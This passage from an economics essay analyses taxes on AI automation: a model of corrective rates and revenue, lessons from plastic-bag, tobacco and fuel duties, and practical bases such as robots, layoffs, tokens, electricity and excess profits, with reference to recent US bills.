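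A government could raise a lot of money by introducing the tax late and much less by introducing it early, but the early tax would be the better policy.

### When the right tax collects nothing

If ℓ is at least as large as *s*, automating a task costs the industry at least as much in sales as it saves in wages, even before integration costs. Joint profit is then highest with no automation. Firms may automate anyway, because each compares the saving with only its own share of the loss.

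Suppose AI costs 0.65 a task instead of 0.30. The saving is then 0.35, the same as the lost sales. With many firms and no tax, firms automate 35% of their tasks. A tax of 0.35 stops this completely, as its designers intended, but it collects nothing, so any programme meant to be funded by the tax would have no money.

The conflict between revenue and correction is sharpest when AI costs nothing to integrate (*k* = 0). If AI costs 0.70 a task, the saving is 0.30 and the lost sales are still 0.35. Every firm automates all its tasks and loses 0.05 on each. A tax of 0.29 leaves every task in the industry automated and collects 0.29 on each, while a tax of 0.31 ends automation and collects zero. The government can get almost the largest possible revenue or the full correction, but it can't get some of each.

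The tax should eliminate AI that saves little money, and would therefore collect no revenue from that AI. As AI gets cheaper, this case becomes less likely.

### Why cheaper AI enlarges the base

The lost sales per task don't depend on the cost of AI. If that cost falls, the corrective rate stays where it is while the gain from automating rises, so firms automate more even though they pay the right tax:

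| Cost of AI per task | Automation without the tax | Automation with a tax of 0.35 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 15% | 0.0525 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 35% | 0.1225 |
| 0.15 | 85% | 50% | 0.175 |
| 0 | 100% | 65% | 0.2275 |

If AI were free, the firm would still automate 65% of tasks under the corrective tax, and revenue would be nearly double what it is when AI costs 0.30. The tax prevents the same 35 percentage points of automation in every row, but the amount of automation that remains varies.

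Easier integration has a similar effect. If *k* fell to 0.5 and AI still cost 0.30, firms would automate everything without a tax, and a tax of up to 0.20 would not change that. With a tax of 0.35, they would automate 70% of their tasks and pay 0.245. If *k* fell to 0.35, they would automate everything despite the tax and pay 0.35 on every task. Full automation would then also meet the joint-profit standard, so the tax would only raise money.

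### What has happened to existing corrective taxes

A tax base may be small because the tax deters people or because the taxed activity has become less attractive for some other reason. The formula for *a* separates these two causes, representing the second as a lower *x*. Revenue figures combine them, and low revenue may also mean that people carry on as before but stop paying the tax.

**Plastic bags.** Ireland introduced a levy of 15 cents a bag in March 2002. Before that, retailers gave away about 1.2 billion bags a year, according to a ministerial answer in the Oireachtas (2006), Ireland's parliament. A forecast that ignored any response by shoppers would have been €180 million a year. In 2003, retailers paid the levy on about 86 million bags, which comes to €13 million, or 7% of that forecast. (The answer warns that the yearly counts are not a precise measure of bags supplied.)

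The number then gradually rose again. Cork City Council's *Plastic Bag Levy* gives 328 bags per person before the levy, 21 just after it began and 31 in 2006. The government responded by raising the levy to 22 cents in July 2007. Use had fallen to about 14 bags per person by the end of 2012, according to another answer in the Oireachtas (2013).

Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reports in *Assessment and collection of plastic bag levy liability* that receipts peaked at €27 million in 2008 and had dropped to €1.4 million by 2023. At 22 cents a bag, the peak corresponds to roughly 123 million bags, slightly more than retailers paid for in 2005, so the higher rate at first seems to have raised more money without much effect on use. The large fall came later, while the rate stayed the same and inflation reduced its real value. The financial crisis may explain some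 of it, since The Journal links the weak receipts up to 2012 to people buying fewer bags after the crisis began. But a 95% fall over fifteen years looks more like a change in shoppers' habits that went beyond what the tax alone would have caused.

Ireland's plastic bag levy was a success, with bags falling from 5% of the country's litter before the levy to an estimated 0.6% in the auditor's latest figures. The environmental fund that received the revenue lost a source of income, but the national budget never depended on the €27 million.

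Britain's tobacco duty raises about £7 billion a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expects this to fall to £6 billion by 2031–32, because higher rates only partly make up for falling consumption. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) also includes a new vaping duty, which is expected to raise £0.7 billion by then. To the extent that revenue is falling because people are smoking less, the tax is succeeding at a moderate cost to the budget, and the government has had years to plan for the loss.

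Australia has fared much worse. Its tobacco excise raised A$16.3 billion in 2019–20. In December 2025, the government expected A$5.5 billion for 2025–26, according to AAP's *Budget takes $8.2b hit thanks to black market tobacco*. The May 2026 budget lowered that forecast to A$4.1 billion, according to Shteyman's *Up in smoke*. Forecasters had accounted for the response to the tax but kept underestimating it.

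A legal pack can cost A$50, and an illegal one as little as A$15. The official responsible for fighting illicit tobacco estimates that up to 60% of cigarettes sold are illegal. If that figure is right, total sales are 2.5 times legal sales, so smoking fell by much less than the 75% fall in revenue, if it fell at all. AAP also reports worse health outcomes and more organised crime.

With Australia's tobacco excise, the lost revenue is both a budget problem and a sign that the correction is failing. A lower excise might raise more money, but it's impossible to tell from the revenue totals, because they don't separate smokers who quit from smokers who switched to illegal packs. The Australian treasurer has refused to cut the excise. For an automation tax, the equivalent of an illegal pack would be a task that AI does but the tax office never counts.

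**Carbon.** A budget could absorb the 17% fall in Sweden's carbon tax revenue, but the fall doesn't show how much the tax reduced emissions. The OBR's older projection for a British carbon price is more informative because it gives both the rate and the revenue. In it, revenue falls from 1.8% of national income to 0.5% while the rate nearly doubles, so taxed emissions per pound of national income must fall by about 85%.

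Such a fall would be a success for climate policy, but it would also leave a budget gap of 1.3% of national income, which is more than fuel duty raises today. The gap would open gradually over decades.

Britain's fuel duty is the clearest case of a corrective tax that a government can't easily do without. It should raise £24 billion in 2026–27, or 0.8% of national income. The OBR expects receipts to peak at £27 billion in 2028–29 and then fall by £2.1 billion by 2031–32, as electric cars replace petrol and diesel ones. It projects that receipts will fall to about half their current level in real terms during the 2030s and almost to zero by 2050, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2025* (2025).

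The OBR's *Fuel duties* (2025), however, attributes past shortfalls in fuel duty receipts mainly to governments repeatedly cancelling planned increases, rather than to the shrinking base. The main rate has not risen since 2011. If it stayed frozen until 2031–32, receipts would average £4 billion a year less than in the current forecast, a bigger loss than that from electric cars over the same period.

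The goal of raising revenue also conflicts with the goal of correcting behavior. In 2023, the OBR lowered its forecast for the electric share of new car sales in 2027 from 67% to 38%. This meant slower progress on emissions, but it raised the OBR's fuel duty forecast by £0.7 billion a year (*Updated electric vehicle assumptions and their fiscal implications*, 2023).

The government plans to respond by taxing electric cars by the mile from April 2028. The rate will be half of what the average petrol or diesel driver pays in fuel duty, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electric Vehicles* (2025). The OBR expects the charge to add over £2 billion a year by 2031–32, about as much as fuel duty revenue will have fallen since its peak. But the charge also makes electric cars less attractive. Green Alliance's *Budget 2025 response briefing* (2025) cites an OBR forecast of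 120,000 fewer electric cars sold over the forecast period, even after grants and other measures that partly offset the charge.

As drivers switch to electric cars, emissions fall, but so does revenue from fuel duty. A new charge on electric cars recovers some of that revenue but gives up a little of the emissions reduction. That doesn't make the charge a mistake, since electric cars also wear out roads and cause traffic jams.

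Fuel duty is a poor guide to how revenue from an automation tax would change over time, however. Bag, tobacco and fuel revenues have fallen or are likely to fall as people give up the taxed activity. Electric cars, the untaxed alternative to petrol, are getting better, whereas with automation the taxed activity itself is getting better, so *x* rises instead of falling. An automation tax at the corrective rate could collect very little in its first years, while AI saves firms little money, and then more every year as AI gets cheaper.

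## What the tax could be charged on in practice

The tax in the model applies to each automated task, but companies don't count those. A clerk who used to write forty letters a day may now check two hundred drafted by software, and nobody can say how many of the clerk's tasks the software took over. A tax office needs to charge the tax on something it can observe, such as a machine, a dismissal or an invoice.

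*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who would pay. Employers would pay only four of the 34: a robot tax, equal taxation of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Twenty-five would fall on data centres, chips, data, or AI companies and their products. The main American bills of 2026 propose taxes from this larger group. A few big suppliers are easier to tax than millions of employers, but they sell the same service to firms that are replacing staff and firms that aren't.

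### Robots

A robot tax charges firms for machines, either directly or by reducing the tax relief for buying them. Factory robots are easy to find because they are expensive and already appear in company accounts, but they are harder to define. Ticket machines, conveyor belts and dishwashers all do work that people once did, and if the law taxed only "robots", manufacturers would have a reason to sell the same equipment under another name. The tax would also miss software, including programs that draft letters clerks once wrote.

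The tax would also fall on some machines that help workers. When Bill Gates first suggested a robot tax in 2017, Robert Seamans of New York University argued that taxing robots that complement workers would lead to less hiring and slower wage growth (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*).

South Korea has come closest to trying a tax on automation. Its "robot tax" was a cut in a tax credit for investment in automation. Such a credit lets a firm subtract a percentage of a machine's price from its tax bill. If the government lowered the percentage from 5 to 3, a machine priced at $100,000 would cost the firm $2,000 more. Faivre and Cen mention empirical work suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

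That is mildly encouraging, but it is limited evidence about a tax designed to replace lost sales. Cutting a credit can't raise a machine's cost by more than the credit was worth. The corrective rate in the example with many firms would more than double the cost of AI. An investment credit also doesn't apply to AI that a firm rents by the month, because the firm isn't buying any equipment.

### Layoffs

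A layoff tax targets the harm more directly, since the lost sales in the model come from workers who lose their wages. It is also well timed, because the firm faces it before making a change that is hard to reverse. But the firm would pay only once for a system that may run for years. To match a corrective tax of $17,500 a year over five years, a layoff tax would have to be about $87,500 per worker, ignoring interest.

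Firms could avoid most of a tax on layoffs by waiting for staff to leave. If 10% of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it sheds 41% of its jobs in five years without laying anyone off. That is more than the 35% automation rate that would maximize joint profits in the example. A new company that uses AI from the start has nobody to lay off, and a bank that ends its contract with an outside call centre dismisses none of its own employees.

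A bakery that closes because it lost its lease would owe the tax even though it had automated nothing. Congress could limit the charge to layoffs caused by AI, but usually only the employer knows the cause. Even without a tax, the government has no reliable count of these layoffs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one bill that would make large employers report them and another that would improve federal tracking. But few employers would report that AI caused a layoff if doing so meant owing $87,500 in tax.

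The charge would also make firms more reluctant to hire, and some would use contractors instead. An employer who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will take over a new job within a few years would have to add $8,750 to the expected cost of filling it.

### Tokens and the bill in Congress

Most recent proposals would tax tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes. AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, as Representative Greg Casar notes in an article published by his office.

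Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (2026) in the House on 6 August. According to a summary, PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large models would pay the larger of two amounts:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens they process
- 3% of what they receive for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies

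These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and rise when it is higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work. Some research and nonprofit uses are exempt. All the revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and house building. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training.

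Suppose a company sells $1 billion of AI services and processes tokens with a market value of $1 billion. It pays 3% of its revenue, or $30 million, because 2% of the token value is only $20 million. If it also runs a legal service on its own model that processes another $1 billion worth of tokens, 2% of the total token value is $40 million, so it pays that instead. The token calculation determines the tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue from AI services.

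*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes a token as an internal accounting unit that a provider can redefine, and prefers a tax based on revenue. Redefinition is mainly a danger for a tax of a fixed number of cents per token. If a company made each token twice as long, it would process half as many, each worth twice as much, and 2% of their value would stay the same. Casar told the *New York Times* that taxing the higher amount prevents companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token", according to an extract in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. The token calculation in his bill is more useful against companies that give AI away or use it themselves.

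A charge per token would depend heavily on how companies count tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and that the number also varies by language. Two firms taxed at the same rate per token could therefore pay different amounts for translating the same contract.

A charge per token can also be much larger than it looks. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a fee of a fraction of a cent per token, according to The AI Daily Brief. Even a hundredth of a cent per token would add $100 to the cost of a million tokens, which is ten times the price if a provider sells them for $10.

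### Which uses of AI should pay?

Gates wants to tax tokens and robots, but has not given a rate. He argues that the tax system favours machines because employers pay payroll tax on wages and can usually write off a robot immediately. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, replies that employers can fully deduct wages as well, which answers his point about the write-off but not the one about payroll tax. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a 10% surcharge on token bills, roughly the rate employers pay in payroll taxes. The money would go into a protected fund for displaced workers.

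Gates also says, in the essay Pringle reports, that the tax should not slow "purely beneficial uses" such as cheaper medicine and education. But a token carries no record of what it was used for. The government could exempt hospitals and schools, but then a hospital could replace its billing clerks tax-free. Exempting particular uses would be more precise, but the tax office would have to rely on what each hospital reported.

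Irwin and colleagues would tax AI services sold to final consumers and exempt those that businesses buy from each other, to avoid discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, likewise distinguish final services from productive investment. This design is sensible for raising revenue, but it would defeat the purpose of an automation tax, because a student using a chatbot would pay the tax and a firm that replaced its call centre with AI would not.

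Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposes nearly the opposite in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. He would tax the tokens that firms use, starting at a low rate and raising it with experience. The September 2026 article is an opinion piece and doesn't specify a figure for the rate. It cites research on AI adoption and on how AI can help workers, but no study of the tax itself.

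Rajan suggests combining the tax with a credit for training workers. Firms could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker remained employed, even if the worker had moved to another company. A credit of $3,000 would take $1,000 a year off the firm's token tax for three years. This would partly separate harmful from harmless automation, because a firm that automates tasks but helps its workers into other jobs would pay less tax. In the model, this rewards firms for raising η.

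### How firms could avoid a token tax

To see how many tokens a model really used, an auditor needs access to its workings. Irwin and colleagues describe how a provider could under-report tokens, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or hide the tokens that a model uses for reasoning before it answers. They propose three kinds of audit:

1. Cloud companies, which run the models, would check the reported numbers against their own records.
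2. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard amount based on typical usage for that kind of model, similar to the "norm" taxes that Norway has used.
3. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself.

They acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved technical problems, so for now only the last and most intrusive would work. A tax charged as a percentage of the bill is easier to check, because the customer also has an invoice and wants to deduct the full amount from its own taxable profit.

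That doesn't help if there is no invoice, as when a firm downloads an open-weight model, which its developer has made freely available, and runs it on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues consider this a core weakness of their proposal and suggest research into international registers of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model to reduce its workforce costs pays the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). This is close to the tax in the economic model, but it brings back the problem of proving that a given system replaced workers. It could also push firms towards open-weight models, because the supplier of a commercial model owes tax however the customer uses it, while a firm running its own model could claim that it was only helping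 its staff.

How many firms would run their own models to escape the tax depends on the rate. Under a 3% tax, the firm with 1,000 tasks, a wage of $50,000 per task and an AI cost of $15,000 would automate about 690 tasks and pay roughly $310,000 a year, which may be too little to justify the expense. At the corrective rate, it would pay $6.1 million a year, enough to fund many engineers and servers. A low rate is therefore fairly easy to enforce but corrects little, while a rate high enough to correct the problem gives firms a strong reason to escape it, as Australia's tobacco excise did for smokers.

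Moving abroad is another way to avoid the tax, but a token tax can limit this by applying wherever the customer is, regardless of where the data centre is. Rajan notes that payments to foreign AI providers are harder for the American authorities to track, though he thinks they can solve this. A multinational might also have a foreign subsidiary buy the tokens and send the results home.

Suppliers can also relabel AI. A company that adds an AI assistant to its office software without raising the price has no separate AI revenue to report. Sanders's bill would force companies to separate their AI businesses from the rest, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* that Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax both AI and digital advertising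 at the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. This broader base gives companies less to gain from relabelling, but more of the tax is unrelated to automation.

### What falling prices do to the tax

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of achieving a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. If the price of a taxed unit fell as fast, a fixed charge per unit that equals 10% of the price today would equal 130% of the price after a year and 1,690% after two. A 10% charge on spending would stay at 10%, but people would have to buy 13 times as many units after a year for it to raise the same revenue.

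The price of tokens may fall more slowly than Epoch AI's figure suggests, because that figure measures the cost of the same performance, and many customers use the savings to buy a better model. The price may also fall faster. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reports an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes, that prices per token have fallen roughly 200-fold a year, which would make a fixed tax rate either confiscatory or trivial.

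The table applies the 13-fold fall to the firm in the example. It shows the yearly tax on one automated task, assuming that the task takes the same number of tokens in both years and that AI suppliers pass on the whole tax:

| Charge | AI costs $15,000 per task | A year later: AI costs $1,154 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of spending | $300 | $23 |
| 3% of spending | $450 | $35 |
| 10% of spending | $1,500 | $115 |
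| Fixed charge, initially 10% of the price | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Corrective rate with many firms | $17,500 | $17,500 |

All the proposed percentages are far below the corrective rate, which would be 117% of spending in the first year and over 1,500% in the second. A 3% tax would lower the automation rate only from 70% to 69.1% and remove about 5% of the loss. A 10% tax would remove 16%.

The rates look more reasonable if most of the lost spending returns and the case for a tax rests on other grounds. Casar's 2% and 3% are within the range that Costinot and Werning estimated for robots, and Weinberg's 10% matches the rate that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo suggested to offset the bias in the American tax code. A percentage also suits offsetting that bias better than a fixed charge, because a government that adds 10% to the cost of both workers and machines favours neither, however cheap the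 machines become.

A tax set as a percentage of AI spending is the wrong design for the lost-sales argument. When AI gets cheaper, a displaced worker loses just as much income as before, but the tax on displacing that worker almost disappears. Revenue falls too. With a 10% tax, the firm automates 670 of its 1,000 tasks in the first year and pays about $1 million in tax. A year later, it automates 975 tasks and pays about $112,000.

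The firm can't make up the difference with volume, because it is running out of tasks to automate. For revenue to hold steady, people would have to use far more AI for other things, and most of the tax would then fall on uses that replace nobody. (The previous section's conclusion that cheaper AI brings in more revenue applies only to a fixed charge per task.)

A fixed charge keeps its deterrent effect on automation but can add a large percentage to the price of cheap, useful work. Suppose a charity pays $100 for AI translation plus $10 in tax. A year later, the translation costs $7.69 and the tax is still $10. The tax now more than doubles the price, though "confiscatory" seems too strong a word because the charity's total bill has fallen from $110 to $17.69. If the tax is charged per token and the cost falls because models need fewer tokens for the same job, the tax per job falls just as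 quickly.

### Computing power and electricity

Governments could instead tax the physical resources AI requires. Electricity is easy to measure because utilities already meter it. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on data centre operators' gross receipts and wants to give priority to people harmed by AI's economic effects.

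A charge on electricity is far too weak as an automation tax. For the tax to reach $17,500 at Salinas's rate, the AI replacing one worker would have to use 1.75 million kilowatt-hours a year, as much as a 200-kilowatt machine running day and night. But Salinas's bill isn't meant to protect jobs. Its revenue could go to public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and the clean-up of hazardous waste. The tax would be better aimed at the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours.

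Data centres are also used for much more than replacing workers. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity used for a search engine counts as AI-related if the search results later help to train a model. In *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, the Reason Foundation objects that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes complements them, in ways that keep changing. A tax on computing power charges both uses equally. The same objection applies to a tax on tokens, but that tax would at least leave out web hosting and weather forecasts.

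Efficiency gains are another problem for a tax on calculations. Irwin and colleagues imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If the model's developer halves the number of calculations needed, the tax also halves, even though the website and any loss of programming work are unchanged. Irwin and colleagues therefore consider tokens a more stable measure of the work AI does, but accept that computing power may be easier to audit.

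Firms can also move the computing abroad. An American insurer could replace its claims staff with AI running in a Canadian data centre and pay no American electricity tax, while a Virginia data centre serving German customers would pay the full tax. Leddy cites Tax Foundation analysts who similarly argue that plans by Wyden and Senator Mark Warner to end tax breaks for American data centres may drive construction to other countries, because the plans don't cover investment there.

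### Profits above a benchmark

A surcharge on unusually high profits would not require counting tokens or tasks. The tax office would compare a firm's current profit with its average profit before it adopted AI and tax the increase. If profit rose from $10 million to $14 million and the surcharge was 25%, the firm would owe $1 million.

Such a surcharge should ideally reach the profit that Bayraktar calls net automation rents. In the paper's model, these are what all the completed tasks would have cost at the going wage, minus the wages actually paid, the cost of automating and any automation tax. Company accounts don't contain this figure. A benchmark based on past profits is a rough substitute, because profits also rise when a firm launches a popular product or a rival goes bankrupt. Casar argues for taxing AI directly partly because profits may have nothing to do with AI.

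The surcharge has an advantage over a token tax because it taxes harmless uses of AI only if they raise the firm's profit, and even then it takes only part of the gain. But for the same reason, it discourages excessive automation no more than an ordinary profit tax does.

In the example with many firms, the surcharge would collect nothing because profits are no higher than before AI. With seven firms, each with 1,000 tasks, each firm's profit rises by about $0.8 million, so a 25% surcharge collects $0.2 million per firm. The corrective tax would collect $5.25 million.

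If displaced workers recovered 60% of their wages instead of 30%, automation would harm other firms less. With many firms, each firm's profit would then rise by $5.25 million and the surcharge would collect $1.3 million. The surcharge therefore raises the least money when the damage is greatest, which makes it a reasonable way to share the gains from AI but a poor source of money for repairing the damage.

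Firms would avoid the tax mainly by exploiting the benchmark and changing where they report profits. New firms have no earlier profits to use as a benchmark. An established firm could raise its benchmark by delaying expenses until after the benchmark years or by buying a company with a profitable past. Multinationals can move patents and software to an affiliate in a low-tax country and pay it for their use, a practice that Irwin and colleagues expect AI companies to continue. Taxing AI developers' own profits would also raise little at present because, according to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable.

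### Taxes that switch themselves on

All these choices depend on how quickly AI displaces workers, which nobody knows. Choi and Connell extend a standard model of automation in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (abstract in TaxProf Blog, *Choi & Connell*, 2026) and conclude that any fixed policy is "unacceptably fragile". A tax that suits an economy where AI replaces workers would do harm in one where AI mostly makes them more productive. An automatic trigger could change the tax as evidence accumulates.

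Casar's bill ties its tax rates to unemployment. The rates stay low unless mass layoffs come, in which case they rise just as the jobs programme needs more money. But unemployment can also rise for reasons other than automation. American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and the bill's formula would have raised the tax on AI in response. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, though an ordinary recession would presumably not qualify.

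A trigger for the profit surcharge could use several indicators instead of one. Bayraktar combines American data on AI adoption, investment, labour income, share ownership and household spending to judge whether the economy is closer to a scenario where automation reduces consumption and capital or one where it increases both. The United States is currently near the boundary between the two, so if the surcharge switched on at that boundary, a small revision to the data could start or stop it. A rate that rose gradually, as in Casar's bill, would avoid such jumps.

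With either trigger, the evidence arrives after many firms have already automated. The higher rate will raise money from those firms and may deter others that are still deciding. It would influence the first wave of automation only if firms expected it years in advance and believed that Congress would let it take effect.

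## What automation and the tax do to the whole public budget

An automation tax also protects the wage tax base, so its own receipts are only part of its effect on tax revenue. Its value as a source of revenue depends on how it changes total tax receipts.

### Counting the wages that stay taxable

Let *t* now stand for the tax rate on wages. Before AI, each task earns a worker *w* and the government *tw*. Once firms automate a share *a* of their tasks, workers lose (1 − η)*w* on each of those tasks. Wage tax and automation tax together then come to

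total revenue = τ*a* + *tw*[1 − (1 − η)*a*]

per task. Firms still choose *a* = (*x* − τ)/*k*. Putting this into the formula and finding the maximum gives a revenue peak at

τ = [*x* + *tw*(1 − η)]/2

The automation tax's own receipts peak when the tax is *x*/2. Total revenue peaks at a higher tax because every task that firms stop automating brings back some wage tax.

As an illustration, take *t* = 0.255, the effective American rate on labour from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo. In the example with many firms, the treasury then loses about 0.18 in wage tax on each automated task, and the peak moves from 0.35 to about 0.44:

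| Tax | Automation | Automation tax collected | Wage tax collected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 0.175 | 52.5% | 0.092 | 0.161 | 0.253 |
| 0.35 | 35% | 0.1225 | 0.193 | 0.315 |
| 0.44 | 26% | 0.114 | 0.209 | 0.323 |
| 0.525 | 17.5% | 0.092 | 0.224 | 0.316 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0 | 0.255 | 0.255 |

The corrective tax of 0.35 collects 0.1225 and preserves about 0.062 of wage tax. For the firm with 1,000 tasks and a wage of $50,000 per task, that is $6.1 million collected and $3.1 million of wage tax preserved each year. A tax of 0.70 stops all automation, so it collects nothing, but it preserves 0.125 of wage tax, slightly more than the corrective tax collects.

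The treasury still loses $3.1 million in wage tax on the 350 tasks that the firm continues to automate. If the government wants to keep funding what it funded before AI, it has to use about half of the $6.1 million in receipts to replace that lost revenue, which leaves only $3 million for a rebate.

Wage taxes also change which automation tax rate a finance ministry would prefer. If displaced workers recovered none of their wages, the corrective rate would be 0.50 and total revenue would peak at a rate of 0.48, so the ministry would have almost no reason to resist the corrective tax. If they recovered 60% of their wages, the corrective rate would be 0.20, but revenue would peak at twice that rate, 0.40. Firms taxed at 0.40 would automate 30% of their tasks, compared with 70% without a tax. The best share is 50%, so the tax would do about as much damage as it prevented.

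### What the formula leaves out

The most obvious omission is the tax on profits, which is 21% for American companies. In the example, the corrective tax raises firms' joint profit by 0.061 per task before they pay the tax, which is 0.1225 per task. If firms can deduct that payment from their taxable profit, profit-tax revenue falls by 0.013 per task, which offsets about a fifth of the wage-tax revenue that the corrective tax preserves.

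That figure is small only because lost sales had offset the firms' gains from automation. If all the lost spending instead comes back to the firms, automation is very profitable, and the same automation tax reduces profit-tax revenue by 0.039. AI suppliers also lose 0.105 in sales. If those sales would all have been profit, the treasury loses another 0.022, and its two losses together nearly cancel the preserved wage tax. Whether the spending returns is uncertain, and it determines both whether the tax corrects anything and whether it helps the rest of the budget.

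The model also holds output fixed, but someone who keeps a job that AI could do more cheaply isn't available for other work. If displaced workers eventually recovered 90% of their wages, the corrective tax would preserve only 0.009 of wage tax. ITIF expects most of them to move into new occupations, in which case the tax would preserve revenue only temporarily.

Benefits have the opposite effect. The formula treats the 30% of wages that displaced workers recover as taxable pay from a new job. If that 30% came entirely from untaxed benefits, the treasury would lose 0.255 in wage tax on each automated task and pay out another 0.30 in benefits. The corrective tax would then save the treasury 0.19 instead of 0.062.

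The wage-tax rate is uncertain. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the 25.5% rate includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, much of which does not go to the treasury. Counting means-tested programmes, disability benefits and unemployment insurance as an implicit tax on work raises the rate to 33.5%. The rate for a given layoff depends on who loses the job, since a lawyer pays a much larger share of income in tax than a cashier.

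### How much of the budget depends on wages

A brief from the research institute RAND, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), puts labour taxes at about two-thirds of US federal revenue, while Korinek and Lockwood put them at three-quarters. The full study behind the brief, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), attributes 84% to individual income and payroll taxes, but that figure includes taxes on business and investment income.

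The brief projects that AI will displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts and software developers among the hardest hit. Its four scenarios vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether firms charge monopoly prices for AI or sell it at cost. Price and Suresh vary the same two conditions in an economy where AI displaces a tenth of the workforce and in one where it displaces everyone.

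Suppose AI replaces a lawyer who paid $60,000 a year in tax. Under monopoly pricing, most of the lawyer's salary turns into company profit. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour, so the treasury might get $30,000 from that profit. If competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost, clients save the money and there is no profit to tax. If the clients spend their savings on something else, the government can tax the people who supply it. But if prices fall across the economy, tax revenue in dollars can fall even though the country produces as much as before, and government debt doesn't fall with it.

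Price and Suresh say that even if displaced workers found jobs with similar pay, the fiscal shock would be equivalent to that of a recession.

An automation tax charged per task would still raise revenue if suppliers sold AI at cost, because it doesn't depend on profits. In the example, AI costs 0.30 per task to supply, but a monopolist charging everyone the same price would earn most by charging 0.65. Firms would then automate 35% of their tasks, the same share as under the corrective tax, but the supplier would collect the markup and the treasury would receive only about a fifth of it through profit tax. Adding an automation tax of 0.35 would cut automation to 17.5%, which is too low. A government facing a monopoly supplier would do better to tax the supplier's profits, and Price and Suresh suggest special taxation, regulation or even nationalisation if a few firms collect windfalls.

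Total revenue can rise even when revenue from wages falls. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030. The gain is limited because so much of the extra income goes to owners of capital. The top federal rate is 37% on labour income, but 23.8% on long-term capital gains and 21% on corporate profits (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). Much capital is also held in retirement accounts and endowments that pay little or no tax. In Iselin and Nunn's slow-growth scenario, revenue in 2030 hardly changes.

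World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* suggests that job losses might not automatically affect the budget beyond AI's effects on growth and income distribution. On this view, the expense comes when politicians decide to help the people who lost their jobs. That seems to underrate unemployment insurance, which pays out without any new decision, but it is a useful warning against counting the same loss twice.

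These projections compare an economy with more AI to one with less. They don't show what an automation tax would do, because the tax would mainly stop the projects that save least. In the example, the corrective tax prevents half of all automation but loses only a quarter of the cost savings, after integration costs. If growth comes mainly from the most productive uses of AI, the tax would put a smaller share of growth at risk than the share of automation it prevents.

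### Evidence from robots and computers

Earlier waves of automation give some idea of what happens to tax revenue. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. They compared changes in tax revenue with changes in industrial robots and in the stock of information and communication technology, both measured per hour worked.

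Up to 2007, countries where robots spread faster collected less tax overall. The clearest fall was in taxes on capital, while taxes on goods made up a growing share of revenue. After 2008, robots had no significant link with tax revenue. For computers and related technology, the study finds no significant effect on total revenue in either period alone, but a negative association over all 22 years.

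The later result is less reassuring than it sounds. The estimate for robots after 2008 is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one, and the period begins with a financial crisis. The regressions also hold wages and capital income constant, so if robots reduce tax revenue by reducing wages, most of that loss would not appear in the robot estimate.

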